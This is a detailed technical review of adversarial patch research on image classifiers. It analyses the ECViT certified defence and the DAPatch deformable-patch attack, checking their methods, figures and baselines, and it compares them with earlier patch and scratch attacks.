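Smoothed vision transformers remained a reference point for later defences. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, criticise smoothing for reducing clean accuracy too much, but credit it with being able to certify an image that an attacker has already patched, which earlier defences based on masking cannot do.

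This is useful because a deployed classifier receives pictures with no indication of whether they are clean. Suppose a picture contains at most one 32×32 patch. Restoring the original pixels would change only that square, and a certificate for the received picture covers every possible change to one such square. The classifier must therefore give the received picture the same label it would give the clean one, so if the label is wrong, the patch did not cause the error.

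Such a certificate is harder to obtain than one for a clean image. With all 224 bands of width 19, suppose a clean picture receives 200 votes for the right class and 24 for a rival. The lead of 176 guarantees the right answer under any patch. If an attacker turns 50 votes, the result becomes 150 against 74. The answer is still right, but a lead of 76 is too small for the defence to certify the patched picture. The clean picture needs a lead of more than 4Δ, or 200 votes, to guarantee a certificate even after the worst attack. A vote of 213 to 11 is just enough, since the worst attack leaves 163 against 61, a lead of 102.

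## March 2022: ECViT, a transformer trained and restructured for certification

Salman and colleagues trained their transformers on image bands using only class labels. Chen and colleagues kept the same vote and proof but changed the training and the attention layers. Their network, ECViT (Efficient Certifiable ViT), learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image as well as to classify it, and processes several bands in one pass.

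The larger of the two ECViT versions, ECViT-B, labels 78.58% of ImageNet images correctly and certifies 41.70% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its certified accuracy is almost ten points higher than the 31.88% of the plain transformer that Chen and colleagues trained for comparison, but only 3.5 points higher than that of Salman and colleagues' plain transformer.

### Reconstructing what the band leaves out

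The training task is modelled on BERT's, in which a language model learns by predicting words missing from a sentence. Chen and colleagues expected the task to teach a transformer to extract more from a narrow band than training on labels alone would.

Pictures are harder to complete than sentences, because one part of a picture often gives little indication of what is in another. A network that starts from a band 37 pixels wide would have to fill in a picture six times as wide. Chen and colleagues therefore split the task into three stages and call the result progressive smoothed image modelling ("smoothing" an image here means blanking out part of it):

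| Stage | Visible part | Part to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 60% of the image | The whole image |
| 2 | 30% | 60%, centred on the visible part |
| 3 | One band of width b | 30%, centred on the band |

In a 224-pixel-wide picture, 30% of the width is about 67 pixels. The region to reconstruct in the last stage is therefore 1.8 times as wide as the band for b = 37 and 3.5 times as wide for b = 19. Going directly from a 19-pixel band to the whole picture would make the region almost 12 times as wide as the band.

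The transformer reconstructs tokens, not pixels. A separate pre-trained network converts the complete picture into one target token per tile, and the transformer has to produce matching output tokens from the visible part alone. Only tiles inside the region for that stage count. If Z_R stands for their target tokens and H_R for the transformer's outputs, training minimises

CE(l, Y) + λ · D(Z_R, H_R), with λ = 1000

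CE(l, Y) is the cross-entropy between the class scores l and the true label Y, which is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. D is the reconstruction error, and its form depends on where the targets come from.

One source is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses pictures into codes and rebuilds them. Chen and colleagues took theirs from a text-to-image system whose codes come from a fixed list, so predicting a code is like choosing a class for each tile, and D is again a cross-entropy. The other source is an ordinary pre-trained vision transformer. D is then the distance ‖Z_R − H_R‖₂, and ECViT learns to produce from a narrow region what the other transformer produces from the whole picture.

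Chen and colleagues set λ to 1000 to balance the gradients of the two terms. They use this value for both kinds of target, although a cross-entropy and a distance can differ greatly in scale. They report no tests of other values.

The printed algorithm also differs from the text. It gives the transformer the region to reconstruct instead of the smaller visible part, so the network would receive the pixels whose tokens it must predict. This is probably a slip, but it could mislead anyone reimplementing the method.

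After the three stages, a final phase fine-tunes the network on bands, with the attention layout it will use for classification. On ImageNet, the three stages and the final phase each last 30 epochs. The total of 120 epochs matches the training time of the plain networks in the comparison, so ECViT's advantage over them does not come from longer training. All versions start from networks pre-trained on whole pictures.

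None of this affects the proof. Better training helps by giving more images a large enough lead.

### Seven bands in one pass

Like the smoothed transformers of Salman and colleagues, ECViT leaves out the tokens of hidden tiles. It also processes neighbouring bands in the same pass. Covering an image of width w takes ⌈w/b⌉ adjacent bands of width b, which is seven for w = 224 and b = 37. In the first pass they start at columns 1, 38, 75, 112, 149, 186 and 223, and the last one wraps around to the left edge. In the next pass, every band moves one column to the right.

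After 37 passes, a band has started at every column, so about b passes replace the original w = 224. The first two passes need seven bands each. The other 35 need only six, because a seventh would repeat an earlier band. The total is 2 × 7 + 35 × 6 = 224 bands.

Within a pass, each token attends only to tokens from its own band, which Chen and colleagues call isolated band unit self-attention. If tokens could attend to other bands, a patch touching one band could change every vote in the pass. With isolation, each band produces the same vote as it would alone, and a 32×32 patch can still affect at most 68 votes. Each band also needs its own class token, since a shared one would let information pass between bands.

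Tiles that straddle two bands raise the same problem as the partly visible tiles in the smoothed transformers. The first band ends at column 37 and the next begins at column 38, but both columns belong to the same 16-pixel tile. Each band needs its own copy of that tile's token, computed with the other band's pixels blanked out. Otherwise a patch could influence more votes than the certificate allows for.

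Chen and colleagues do not explain how they handle these tiles. They give the number of tokens per band as hb/p², where h is the image height, b the band width and p the tile width. For b = 37 this gives 32.4, which is not a whole number. A band of that width touches three or four tile columns, or 42 or 56 tokens. Nothing suggests that they made a mistake here, but outsiders cannot easily check. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), who developed the later patch defence *PatchCURE*, found no public code or weights for ECViT and had to re-implement the way it processes bands.

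Grouping the bands replaces 224 passes with 37 larger ones, so it saves no tokens beyond those already dropped. A band has 45.5 tokens on average, so a pass with six bands contains about 273, compared with 196 for a whole picture. All 224 bands together contain as many tokens as 52 whole pictures, however they are grouped. This agrees with the estimate by Xiang and colleagues that both ECViT and the smoothed ViT-B of Salman and colleagues need 920.8 billion operations per image, about 52 times the 17.6 billion of an undefended ViT-B. Grouping can still save time, because a GPU usually handles a few large batches more efficiently than many small ones.

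### ImageNet results and the missing comparison

Chen and colleagues tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives their results for b = 37, with the corresponding figures from Salman and colleagues added:

| Network | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-S, Chen and colleagues | 69.01% | 33.37% | 28.07% | 24.15% |
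| Plain ViT-S, Salman and colleagues | 67.1% | 35.3% | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| ECViT-S | 69.88% | 35.03% | 29.74% | 25.74% |
| Plain ViT-B, Chen and colleagues | 74.68% | 37.61% | 31.88% | 27.44% |
| Plain ViT-B, Salman and colleagues | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| ECViT-B | 78.58% | 47.39% | 41.70% | 37.26% |

Chen and colleagues' tables omit the method of Salman and colleagues, which had been public for five months. The two groups may have worked largely in parallel, since both papers appeared at CVPR 2022, but the omission makes ECViT look better than it should. ECViT-B does outperform Salman and colleagues' plain ViT-B, by 5.4 points in clean accuracy and 3.5 points in certified accuracy against a 2% patch. ECViT-S has higher clean accuracy than their plain ViT-S but certifies slightly fewer images at all three patch sizes.

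The comparison is inexact because Salman and colleagues used width 37 only for testing, while ECViT trains on bands of the same width it uses in testing. That should favour ECViT somewhat, which makes the small network's result more surprising.

Much of ECViT-B's apparent gain thus comes from a weak baseline. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the plain ViT-B certified fewer images than ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network of about the same size, which reached 36.69% against a 2% patch. Salman and colleagues had found transformers clearly ahead. A gap of more than six points is unlikely to come from the cause Chen and colleagues propose, that blank areas reduce a transformer's accuracy when it processes them along with the band, because Salman and colleagues saw almost no change in accuracy when they dropped the blank tokens. A more plausible cause is the training set-up, which also differed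 between the two groups' ResNet baselines. Their voting rules differed too, and with Chen and colleagues' threshold, one band can vote for up to four classes.

Two of the paper's comparisons with earlier defences are wrong. The abstract describes the step from PatchGuard's 26.00% to 41.70% as "a nearly 1-fold increase", but a one-fold increase would be a doubling to 52%, and the actual rise is 60%. In the discussion of ImageNet, Chen and colleagues understate ECViT's lead over BagCert as 7.48 points in clean accuracy and 9.47 in certified accuracy, which are the differences in their CIFAR-10 table. The ImageNet leads are 32.58 and 18.70 points.

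ECViT-B performs better with wider bands. As the band width b increases from 19 to 37, its clean accuracy rises from 73.49% to 78.58%, and its certified accuracy against a 2% patch rises from 40.72% to 41.70%. Chen and colleagues tested nothing wider, so 37 may not be the best width. ECViT-S certifies the most images at b = 25.

ECViT-B still certifies roughly 17% of images against a patch covering 10% of the image, or about 71 pixels wide. If this figure is for b = 37, as the headline results are, the patch can touch 107 of the 224 bands, so the winning class must lead by more than 214 votes. With one vote per band and a single rival class, at least 220 bands would have to agree. At this band width, even a unanimous vote could not certify an image against a patch wider than 75 pixels.

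### Which parts of the training help

To test the three stages, Chen and colleagues also trained versions of ECViT-B that skip the last one or two and go straight to fine-tuning, with the same total number of epochs. The table shows certified accuracy against a 2% patch:

| Source of the targets | Band width | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 19 | 38.00% | 39.69% | 40.72% |
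| VAE | 25 | 39.56% | 40.49% | 40.79% |
| VAE | 37 | 38.78% | 40.73% | 41.70% |
| Pre-trained ViT | 19 | 37.64% | 39.01% | 40.03% |
| Pre-trained ViT | 25 | 38.39% | 39.91% | 40.93% |
| Pre-trained ViT | 37 | 39.24% | 39.94% | 40.84% |

Each added stage raises certified accuracy, and the two later stages together add between 1.2 and 2.9 points. They raise clean accuracy by less than one point in all six cases, so the gain evidently comes from more bands agreeing on pictures that the vote already labelled correctly.

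The experiment lacks a version with isolated attention and no reconstruction. At b = 37, the plain ViT-B certifies 31.88% and the one-stage version with VAE targets 38.78%, but these networks differ in both training task and attention, so the 6.9-point gain could come from either. The results of Salman and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their ViT-B also drops hidden tokens and does no reconstruction. Its certified accuracy was within one point of the one-stage results with VAE targets at all three widths. Although the set-ups differ, this suggests that the first stage adds little to a well-trained plain transformer and that the benefit comes from the later stages, where the network has to work from narrower regions.

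Chen and colleagues conclude that the VAE provides better targets than the pre-trained ViT. Its targets are better by 0.7 points at width 19 and 0.9 points at width 37, but worse by 0.1 points at width 25. The method clearly works with both, though without repeated training runs it is hard to tell whether such small differences are due to chance.

### CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 results give better evidence for the method, at least for the larger network. Chen and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, enlarged from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels, with bands four pixels wide at the original scale. Salman and colleagues used the same band width:

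| Network | Clean | Certified, 2×2 patch | Certified, 4×4 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-S, Chen and colleagues | 80.40% | 61.50% | 51.78% |
| Plain ViT-S, Salman and colleagues | 88.4% | 75.0% | 63.8% |
| ECViT-S | 87.56% | 73.82% | 65.10% |
| Plain ViT-B, Chen and colleagues | 91.28% | 78.10% | 70.78% |
| Plain ViT-B, Salman and colleagues | 90.8% | 78.1% | 67.6% |
| ECViT-B | 93.48% | 82.80% | 76.38% |

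Here the plain ViT-B from Chen and colleagues is at least as good as the one from Salman and colleagues, so a weak baseline cannot explain ECViT-B's gain of 5.6 points against 4×4 patches. Sampling error on the 5,000 test images is also too small to explain the gain, at a little over one point either way.

Chen and colleagues also use a weak baseline for the small network. They report that ECViT-S improves certified accuracy by about 13 points over their plain ViT-S, but against 4×4 patches that ViT-S scores 12 points lower than Salman and colleagues' ViT-S. Compared with the stronger baseline, ECViT-S is 1.3 points better against 4×4 patches and 1.2 points worse against 2×2 patches.

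Adding stages also helps less consistently on this dataset. With bands of width 4, ECViT-B's certified accuracy against 4×4 patches rises from 74.56% with one stage to 75.98% with two and 76.38% with three. For ECViT-S, it falls from 62.60% with one stage to 62.38% with two, then rises to 65.10% with three.

Reconstruction helps the larger transformer more than the smaller one on both datasets. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this. Perhaps the smaller one has too little capacity to learn both tasks well, but no experiment tests that.

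### How fast it is

Chen and colleagues timed a complete vote on 1,024 ImageNet images, including data preparation. The plain ViT-B took 136.75 seconds and ECViT-B at b = 37 took 40.50, making it 3.4 times as fast. They report a speed-up of 4 to 8 times in a passage about b = 37, but only the narrower bands reach that range. ECViT-B took 22.72 seconds at b = 25 and 16.63 at b = 19, making it 6.0 and 8.2 times as fast as the plain ViT-B.

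Salman and colleagues report 58.7 seconds for their ViT-B at b = 37, but they used an A100 GPU and excluded the time for loading data. Chen and colleagues used older V100 GPUs, yet their plain ViT-B made 224 full passes in less time than the A100 would have taken. Salman and colleagues measured 0.95 seconds per pass, which comes to 213 seconds for 224 passes. Chen and colleagues may have used several GPUs or lower-precision arithmetic, but they give no details.

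Most of this difference disappears when each time is expressed in full passes of the same network on the same machine. At b = 37, ECViT-B takes as long as 66 full passes of ViT-B, and the version by Salman and colleagues takes as long as 62. By this measure, isolated attention is no faster than dropping tokens.

Xiang and colleagues later ran ECViT and the smoothed ViT-B on one workstation GPU, using their own re-implementation of ECViT. With four images per batch, ECViT processed 2.25 images per second and the smoothed ViT-B processed 0.8. For a single image, both needed about 1.6 seconds. Grouping the bands therefore seems to increase speed only when several images are processed together. An undefended ViT-B on the same GPU processed 191.7 images per second, about 85 times as many as ECViT.

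Skipping bands would probably save far more time. Using only every tenth band at b = 37 cut the time for the ViT-B of Salman and colleagues from 58.7 to 5.9 seconds per 1,024 images and lowered its certified accuracy from 38.2% to 36.1%. ECViT's design would also allow this, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

### Is it practical?

The word "practical" in the paper's title is easiest to justify for clean accuracy, where Chen and colleagues compare their 78.58% with a normal ResNet-101. ECViT-B loses about three points compared with the undefended ViT-B that Salman and colleagues tested, while Salman and colleagues' own defence loses almost nine at the same band width. For someone who mostly receives unattacked pictures, this smaller loss is arguably a bigger improvement than the gain in certified accuracy.

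ECViT-B certifies fewer than half of ImageNet images, even against a patch covering only 1% of the image. Against a 2% patch, it certifies about 42 out of 100 images and correctly classifies another 37 without a proof. Chen and colleagues ran no patch attacks on ECViT, so their paper doesn't show how many of those 37 answers an attacker could change.

ECViT's speed is another obstacle for a system that has to process video or many pictures at once. Later work suggests that most of ECViT's computation was avoidable. Xiang and colleagues also restrict attention to vertical bands, but they use only seven fixed bands, each two tile columns wide and aligned with the tile grid. Their network makes one main pass per image, followed by checks that mask out parts of the result and take little computation. It reached 78.3% clean and 44.2% certified accuracy against a 2% patch at 189.9 images per second,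 almost the speed of an undefended ViT-B. Some of its accuracy may come from better pre-training. PatchCleanser, which masks the image itself, reached 61.1% certified accuracy in the same comparison, but at 2.1 images per second it is no faster than ECViT.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge one limitation, their assumption that patches are square "rather than rectangular or irregular in shape". They do not say what happens to the guarantee when a patch has another shape.

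## 2022: how a deformable patch is represented and optimised

*Shape Matters*, by Chen and colleagues, uses irregular patch shapes for attack. Its method, DAPatch, starts with a circular patch and adjusts its shape and colours together. "Deformable" here refers only to the patch's outline and is unrelated to deformable convolutions and deformable transformers, which are network designs.

### Why a hard edge gives no gradient

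Attackers can improve the texture δ by gradient steps, but they can't improve the outline this way if the mask M contains only ones and zeros. Suppose the centre of a pixel lies 0.3 pixels outside the outline. Moving the outline outwards by 0.1 pixels leaves the mask value at 0 and the loss unchanged, while moving it by 0.4 pixels changes the value to 1. The loss is therefore flat between sudden jumps, so its gradient with respect to the outline is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to choose which way to move the outline.

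Chen and colleagues describe the patch's outline with a few dozen numbers and make the mask change smoothly as those numbers change. Searching over the mask directly would be impractical, because a 224×224 image has 50,176 mask values.

### From rays to a mask

The patch's outline is a polygon around a fixed centre O. R rays extend from O at equal angles, and the attacker can change only their lengths r. With R = 36, the rays are 10° apart, and lines joining the ends of neighbouring rays complete 36 triangles that meet at O. A patch covering 2% of a 224×224 image has about 3,000 colour values, but 36 ray lengths determine its outline.

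The same description was already used in image segmentation, where the task is to trace the objects in a photograph. In *PolarMask*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict an object's centre and the lengths of 36 rays. They could compare the predicted lengths directly with those of a hand-labelled outline, so their gradients never had to pass through a mask. An attacker has no correct outline and can only use the classifier's loss, which depends on pixels, so each ray length has to affect the pixels smoothly.

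For each pixel C, the program finds the two rays that C lies between. It needs to do this only once because the angles never change. The two rays end at A and B, and the line from O through C meets AB, the outer edge of triangle OAB, at a point D. The ratio |CO|/|DO| is below 1 if C is inside the patch and above 1 if it is outside.

Chen and colleagues find D by solving the equations of the two lines. The same distance follows from the areas of the triangles. If Δθ is the angle between the rays and φ is the angle between OA and OC, then

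|DO| = r_A · r_B · sin Δθ / (r_A · sin φ + r_B · sin(Δθ − φ))

For example, let r_A = 20 and r_B = 16 pixels, and let C lie midway between the rays, 18 pixels from O. Then |DO| is 17.71 and the ratio is 1.016, so C is just outside. If the attacker lengthens r_A to 21, |DO| becomes 18.09 and the ratio falls to 0.995, which puts C just inside.

### A soft edge less than a pixel wide

The last step turns the ratio into a mask value with the function

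Φ(x) = (tanh(λ(x − 1)) + 1) / 2, with λ = −100

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Because λ is negative, Φ is close to 1 inside the patch, exactly 0.5 on the edge and close to 0 outside:

| Ratio \|CO\|/\|DO\| | Mask value Φ | Slope of Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.0000004 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | −3.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | −50 |
| 1.02 | 0.02 | −3.5 |

The mask value has a useful slope only at pixels very close to the edge. In the example above, lengthening r_A by one pixel raises the mask value of C from 0.04 to 0.74, but the mask value of a pixel at ratio 0.90 would hardly change. On a circular patch covering 2% of the image, with a radius of about 18 pixels, the zone between ratios 0.98 and 1.02 is 0.7 pixels wide and contains about 80 pixels, compared with about 1,000 in the whole patch.

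The chain rule shows what makes a ray grow or shrink. For ray i, the effect on the loss L through the attacked image x_adv is

∂L/∂r_i = Σ over pixels C of ∂L/∂x_adv(C) · (δ(C) − x(C)) · ∂M(C)/∂r_i

The middle factor is the difference between the patch's colour and the original colour at C. A ray therefore grows if replacing original pixels with patch pixels near its end would raise the loss. Since only pixels near the edge contribute, the patch can reach a more vulnerable part of the image only by growing towards it. Chen and colleagues fix the centre at a random position so that any gain comes from shape rather than placement.

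### Outlines that a ray crosses several times

Each ray has only one length, so it crosses the outline exactly once. The outline can therefore be a star, but not a ring or a hook that curls back on itself. Xie and colleagues had the same problem with real objects and kept only the farthest crossing on each ray, which fills in any gaps.

Chen and colleagues allow several crossings by giving each ray several lengths. They call each set of lengths an anchor and define the next set by adding a margin e to the previous one:

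r^(i+1) = r^(i) + e^(i)

Chen, Li and colleagues explain only the single-anchor version in detail and do not give the rule for combining several anchors into a mask. A natural rule would switch between patch and original image at each crossing. With three anchors, the patch would cover a ray from O to the first crossing and from the second to the third. If Φ₀, Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the masks for the three sets of lengths, the combined mask would be Φ₀ − Φ₁ + Φ₂. This would fit the paper's *Appendix*, which describes multi-anchor patches with hollow interiors.

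Using three anchors triples the number of shape parameters to 108. Under a 2% area limit, this raised the attack success rate by only one to two percentage points on the three networks tested. One anchor therefore gives most of the benefit, and Chen and colleagues use one in their main experiments. Later attacks describe the outline with splines or Fourier series instead of straight edges.

### Optimising outline and texture together

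The attack runs for 100 iterations on each image, starting from a circle filled with random noise. In each of the first 69 iterations, the program

1. builds the soft mask from the current ray lengths and pastes the texture onto the clean image;
2. runs the classifier and computes the loss and its gradients;
3. moves every colour value by 8 levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that raises the loss;
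4. lengthens or shortens each ray by one pixel, again in the direction that raises the loss, but never lets it become shorter than one pixel.

In symbols, with step sizes α and γ, the two updates are

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L) and r ← r + γ · sign(∇L)

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so a ray with a weak gradient moves as far as one with a strong gradient. The program updates texture and outline in the same iteration, using gradients from one pass through the network.

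The printed algorithm computes the texture gradient for the whole attacked image, including pixels outside the mask, so δ also changes there, though the changes are not yet visible. When the outline later reaches such a pixel, its colour is already better than random noise.

In iteration 70, the program replaces the soft mask with a hard one. A soft mask value of 0.7 mixes 70% patch colour with 30% original colour, but a real patch pixel replaces the original completely. Hardening the mask changes the colours along the edge, so the texture no longer fits perfectly. In the last 30 iterations, the program keeps the outline fixed and adjusts only the texture, one level at a time.

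The paper and its appendix differ on which image each new patch is pasted onto. An equation in the paper uses the attacked image from the previous iteration. This would leave texture wherever the patch had been, so the attacker would change more pixels than the final mask covers. The appendix algorithm avoids this by starting from the clean image at each iteration.

### The sign of the area penalty

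A larger patch is a stronger attack, so the outline needs a limit. Chen and colleagues report that the area grows indefinitely without one. Their loss is ordinarily L_adv, the cross-entropy. If the patch exceeds the permitted area, they add a penalty equal to the average mask value multiplied by a weight β:

L = L_adv + β · mean(M), with β = 200

This formula has the wrong sign. The updates increase L, so adding the patch's area to L rewards a larger patch. The penalty must enter with the opposite sign:

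L = L_adv − β · mean(M)

The sign error is probably only in the printed equations, because a large β kept the area within the limit in the experiments, which the printed formula could not have done. Neither the paper nor its appendix links to code that would confirm this, so anyone reimplementing DAPatch has to correct the sign themselves.

The corrected formula also helps explain how β behaves. If the attacker lengthens one ray of an 18-pixel circle by one pixel, the patch gains about three pixels. The area penalty then rises by about 0.012 at β = 200, but by only 0.0006 at β = 10. The ray shrinks if this increase exceeds the gain in cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues found that β = 10 did not control the area well, presumably because the gain was often larger than the penalty. They also found that once β was large, increasing it further hardly mattered. Sign steps should have this effect,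 because a ray that already shrinks by one pixel per step cannot shrink faster under a heavier penalty.

When all 36 rays shrink at once, a circle covering 2% of the image drops to about 1.8%. The area then grows again until it passes the limit. This may partly explain why finished patches usually cover only about 1.7% of the image when the limit is 2%.

### How much depends on the settings

The attack is sensitive to λ, which sets the sharpness of the soft edge. The table shows the success rate of untargeted attacks with a 2% area limit on MobileNet V2 (a small convolutional network), ViT-B/16 and ResNet-152. For comparison, the last row gives the lowest success rate on each network among five fixed-shape attacks: GAP and LaVAN, each with square and circular patches, and PS-GAN.

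| λ | MobileNet V2 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 89.9% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| −50 | 94.9% | 88.9% | 86.8% |
| −100 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 93.1% |
| −300 | 93.6% | 86.1% | 84.0% |
| −500 | 92.6% | 84.8% | 83.1% |
| Weakest fixed-shape attack | 95.5% | 90.2% | 88.3% |

At every tested value of λ except −100, DAPatch does worse than all five fixed-shape attacks. The figures for −100 match the main results exactly, so Chen and colleagues appear to have compared values of λ on the same 1,000 images they used for the main comparison. Choosing λ on separate images would have been fairer, although the differences are too large to be just luck.

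Chen and colleagues say only that tanh at this setting brings the mask close to binary. That explains the poor result at λ = −10, where the soft edge of an 18-pixel circle is about seven pixels wide and making it binary changes much of the patch. It doesn't explain why still sharper edges do worse. A sharper edge leaves fewer pixels that give each ray a gradient, but a ray with no gradient would keep its length. The patch would then remain a circle and should do about as well as a circular GAP patch, which reached 91.2% on ResNet-152. Perhaps weak gradients push the rays in poor directions, or the patches end up smaller, but the paper gives no patch areas for these tests.

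The results are less sensitive to the number of rays. At the 0.5% area limit, going from 20 to 36 rays raised the success rate by 6.0 points. The gains levelled off at around 120 rays, which did little better than 36 and more than doubled the computing time, so Chen and colleagues used 36. The plateau is probably due to the pixel grid, since on a circle covering 0.5% of the image, the ends of neighbouring rays are about 1.6 pixels apart with 36 rays and half a pixel apart with 120. Xie and colleagues saw a similar plateau in segmentation, where average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 26.2 with 18 rays to 27.7 with 36 and was 27.6 with 72.

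Chen and colleagues tested when to switch to a hard mask on MobileNet V2 and got the best results by switching after about 70% of the iterations. The timing mattered most for small patches, probably because a larger share of their pixels lie along the edge, where hardening the mask changes the colours.

### Earlier attacks that optimised shape

Chen and colleagues claim that previous work always assumed a fixed patch shape. This is true of GAP, LaVAN and PS-GAN, their main points of comparison, but other attackers had already optimised the shape of the region they changed.

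In December 2019, Jere, Rossi and colleagues attacked classifiers with lines and curves drawn across the image, in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*. Their black-box attack used only the classifier's output scores, so it did not matter that a hard edge has no gradient. They used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate scratches. For each candidate, it adds the difference between two others to a third, mixes the result with the candidate and keeps the new version if it attacks at least as well. With scratches covering less than 5% of the pixels, they made a ResNet-50 output a chosen class for 98.77% of ImageNet images. They had first tried fixing the scratches' positions and changing only their colours, but the search often got stuck.

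Several of the same researchers refined the idea in April 2022. Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scratches*, draw each scratch as a second-order Bézier curve, a smooth curve determined by three control points:

B(t) = (1 − t)² P₀ + 2(1 − t)t P₁ + t² P₂, for t from 0 to 1

The curve starts at P₀, ends at P₂ and bends towards P₁. Six numbers give the points' coordinates and three give the colour, so the attacker searches over only nine values per scratch. Each colour component is either 0 or 255, which leaves eight possible colours. As each scratch has a single colour, the attack depends heavily on the curve's position and shape. Some of these attacks succeeded on ImageNet by changing 50 pixels.

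The closest precedent is a gradient-based attack on object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) designed patches to evade a second network trained to detect adversarial patches. They built the patch region from ten rectangles and used gradients to adjust each one's position, width and height. To make this possible, they softened the edges with a cosine curve. A rectangle with a nominal width of 20 pixels has full strength up to 5 pixels from its centre line and fades to zero at 15. This edge is much softer than DAPatch's and remains visible in the finished patches.

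Zhu and colleagues also penalise area, but they minimise their total loss, so adding the penalty is correct. They alternate between updating the region and updating the texture because they expected simultaneous updates to be unstable. Chen and colleagues update both at once and do not compare the two approaches.

DAPatch still differs from this earlier work. It uses gradients to shape one patch with an almost hard edge, which completely replaces the pixels beneath it. Zhu and colleagues add a faint texture to the original image, while the scratch attacks do not use gradients to shape the outline. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that DAPatch was new in using gradients to optimise the outline of a conventional patch against image classifiers.

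The results of Zhu and colleagues also cast doubt on how much a complicated outline helps. Their success rate against the Faster R-CNN detector rose from 22.4% with five rectangles to 63.6% with ten and 68.5% with fifteen, with the total patch area limited to 10% of the object. The rectangles could have joined into more complex shapes, but in the examples they stayed apart. Zhu and colleagues took this to suggest that spreading patches out may save more area than making their shapes more complex. Single-anchor DAPatch cannot be used to test this idea, because its rays always enclose one connected region around O.

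## 2022: what the deformable patch experiments show

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues tested whether a patch's outline can fool a network by itself and whether optimising the outline strengthens an ordinary textured patch. On ImageNet photographs, they found a clear gain for small patches, but it shrinks as the patch grows and almost disappears when the patch covers 3% of the image.

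### Images, networks and rival attacks

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 500 images from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They had white-box access to the networks and made a separate patch for every image, with the patch's centre fixed at a randomly chosen point. They attacked seven networks: VGG19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, MobileNet V2, EfficientNet-b7 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B.

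Chen and colleagues compared DAPatch with the same five fixed-shape attacks as in the tests of edge sharpness, based on GAP, LaVAN and PS-GAN. They ran GAP separately on each image too, so it is stronger here than as a universal sticker. GAP raises the cross-entropy of the true class, while LaVAN also raises the score of the strongest wrong class. DAPatch also uses cross-entropy, so the circular GAP patch is nearly the same attack with a fixed outline.

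Before the attack, all seven networks had an error rate of 0%. A random sample of ImageNet would not give this result, so Chen and colleagues must have kept only images that the networks classified correctly. Existing errors therefore do not inflate the attack's success rates, but the images are easier than average.

The area limits are approximate. On EfficientNet-b7, deformed patches with a 3% limit cover 3.014% of the image on average, so some must exceed the limit. But on most networks the deformed patches are 10 to 20% smaller than the squares and circles, which puts DAPatch at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues average only over successful attacks and give no areas for failed ones.

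### Plain white patches

To isolate the effect of shape, Chen and colleagues made the patch white and optimised only its outline. They also tested its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around it. The table shows success rates at the 3% limit:

| Network | White circle | White square | Deformed white patch | Its convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2 | 6.8% | 4.4% | 25.8% | 9.1% |
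| ViT-B/16 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 23.6% | 5.0% |

The labels for circles and squares may be swapped, because the areas listed for "circles" are exactly those of squares 16, 22, 32 and 39 pixels wide. This hardly matters here because both shapes almost always fail.

The comparison with the hull is informative. On ResNet-152, the deformed patch covers 2.4% of the image and its hull 5.7%. The hull hides everything the patch hides and more, yet it fools the network far less often. Neither the area covered nor the loss of the pixels underneath can therefore explain the patch's success. (The size of the hull also matters for certificates, because a square large enough to contain the patch must contain its hull.)

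It is less clear that shape, rather than texture, is responsible. A white patch with deep notches makes a pattern of white areas and strips of photograph, and the network may react to this pattern much as it would to a coarse texture. Filling in the notches, as the hull does, destroys the pattern. Small changes can also ruin an optimised texture, so the hull's failure doesn't show that outlines have a special effect.

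The circles and squares are also weak controls because Chen and colleagues did not optimise them. The attacker could adjust the deformed patch's 36 ray lengths for each photograph, while the circle stayed in its randomly chosen position. Fixing the positions keeps their effect out of the results, but the experiment then compares an optimised patch with an unoptimised one. Chen and colleagues did not test a white circle that could move, with the same number of gradient steps, which would show whether an attacker gains more from changing the outline than from changing the position.

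The nearest published substitute is an attack in *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), which places three plain grey rectangles on each image. It uses reinforcement learning to choose their positions and sizes, with a reward for lowering the true class's probability while covering little area. On 1,000 ImageNet images, this reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to zero while covering an average of 6.6% of the image. When the search could also choose the colours, covering 5.4% was enough. On MobileNet V2, the coloured rectangles needed to cover 4.1%, while deformed white patches of about that size succeeded on 35.7% of images.

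The comparison is far from exact. Yang and colleagues set no limit on area, so difficult images could receive much larger rectangles, and they allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. Their program could also make a rectangle long and thin, which is a limited form of shape optimisation. Still, plain patches with simple outlines can evidently be very effective if the attacker can search for good positions.

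Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured the effect of position by itself. They shrank existing textured patches to 25×25 pixels and tried them across a dense grid of positions on ImageNet photographs. At a random position, each of two patches fooled ResNet-50 on 19% of the images it normally got right. At the best position for each image, they fooled it on 79% and 82%. The figures don't carry over to white patches, which have no texture, but an experiment that leaves out position can miss a large effect.

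The white-patch test is therefore evidence that optimising only the outline can turn an almost harmless white patch into one that fools a network on a fifth to a quarter of easy images, but not that the outline matters more than position.

### Shape and texture together

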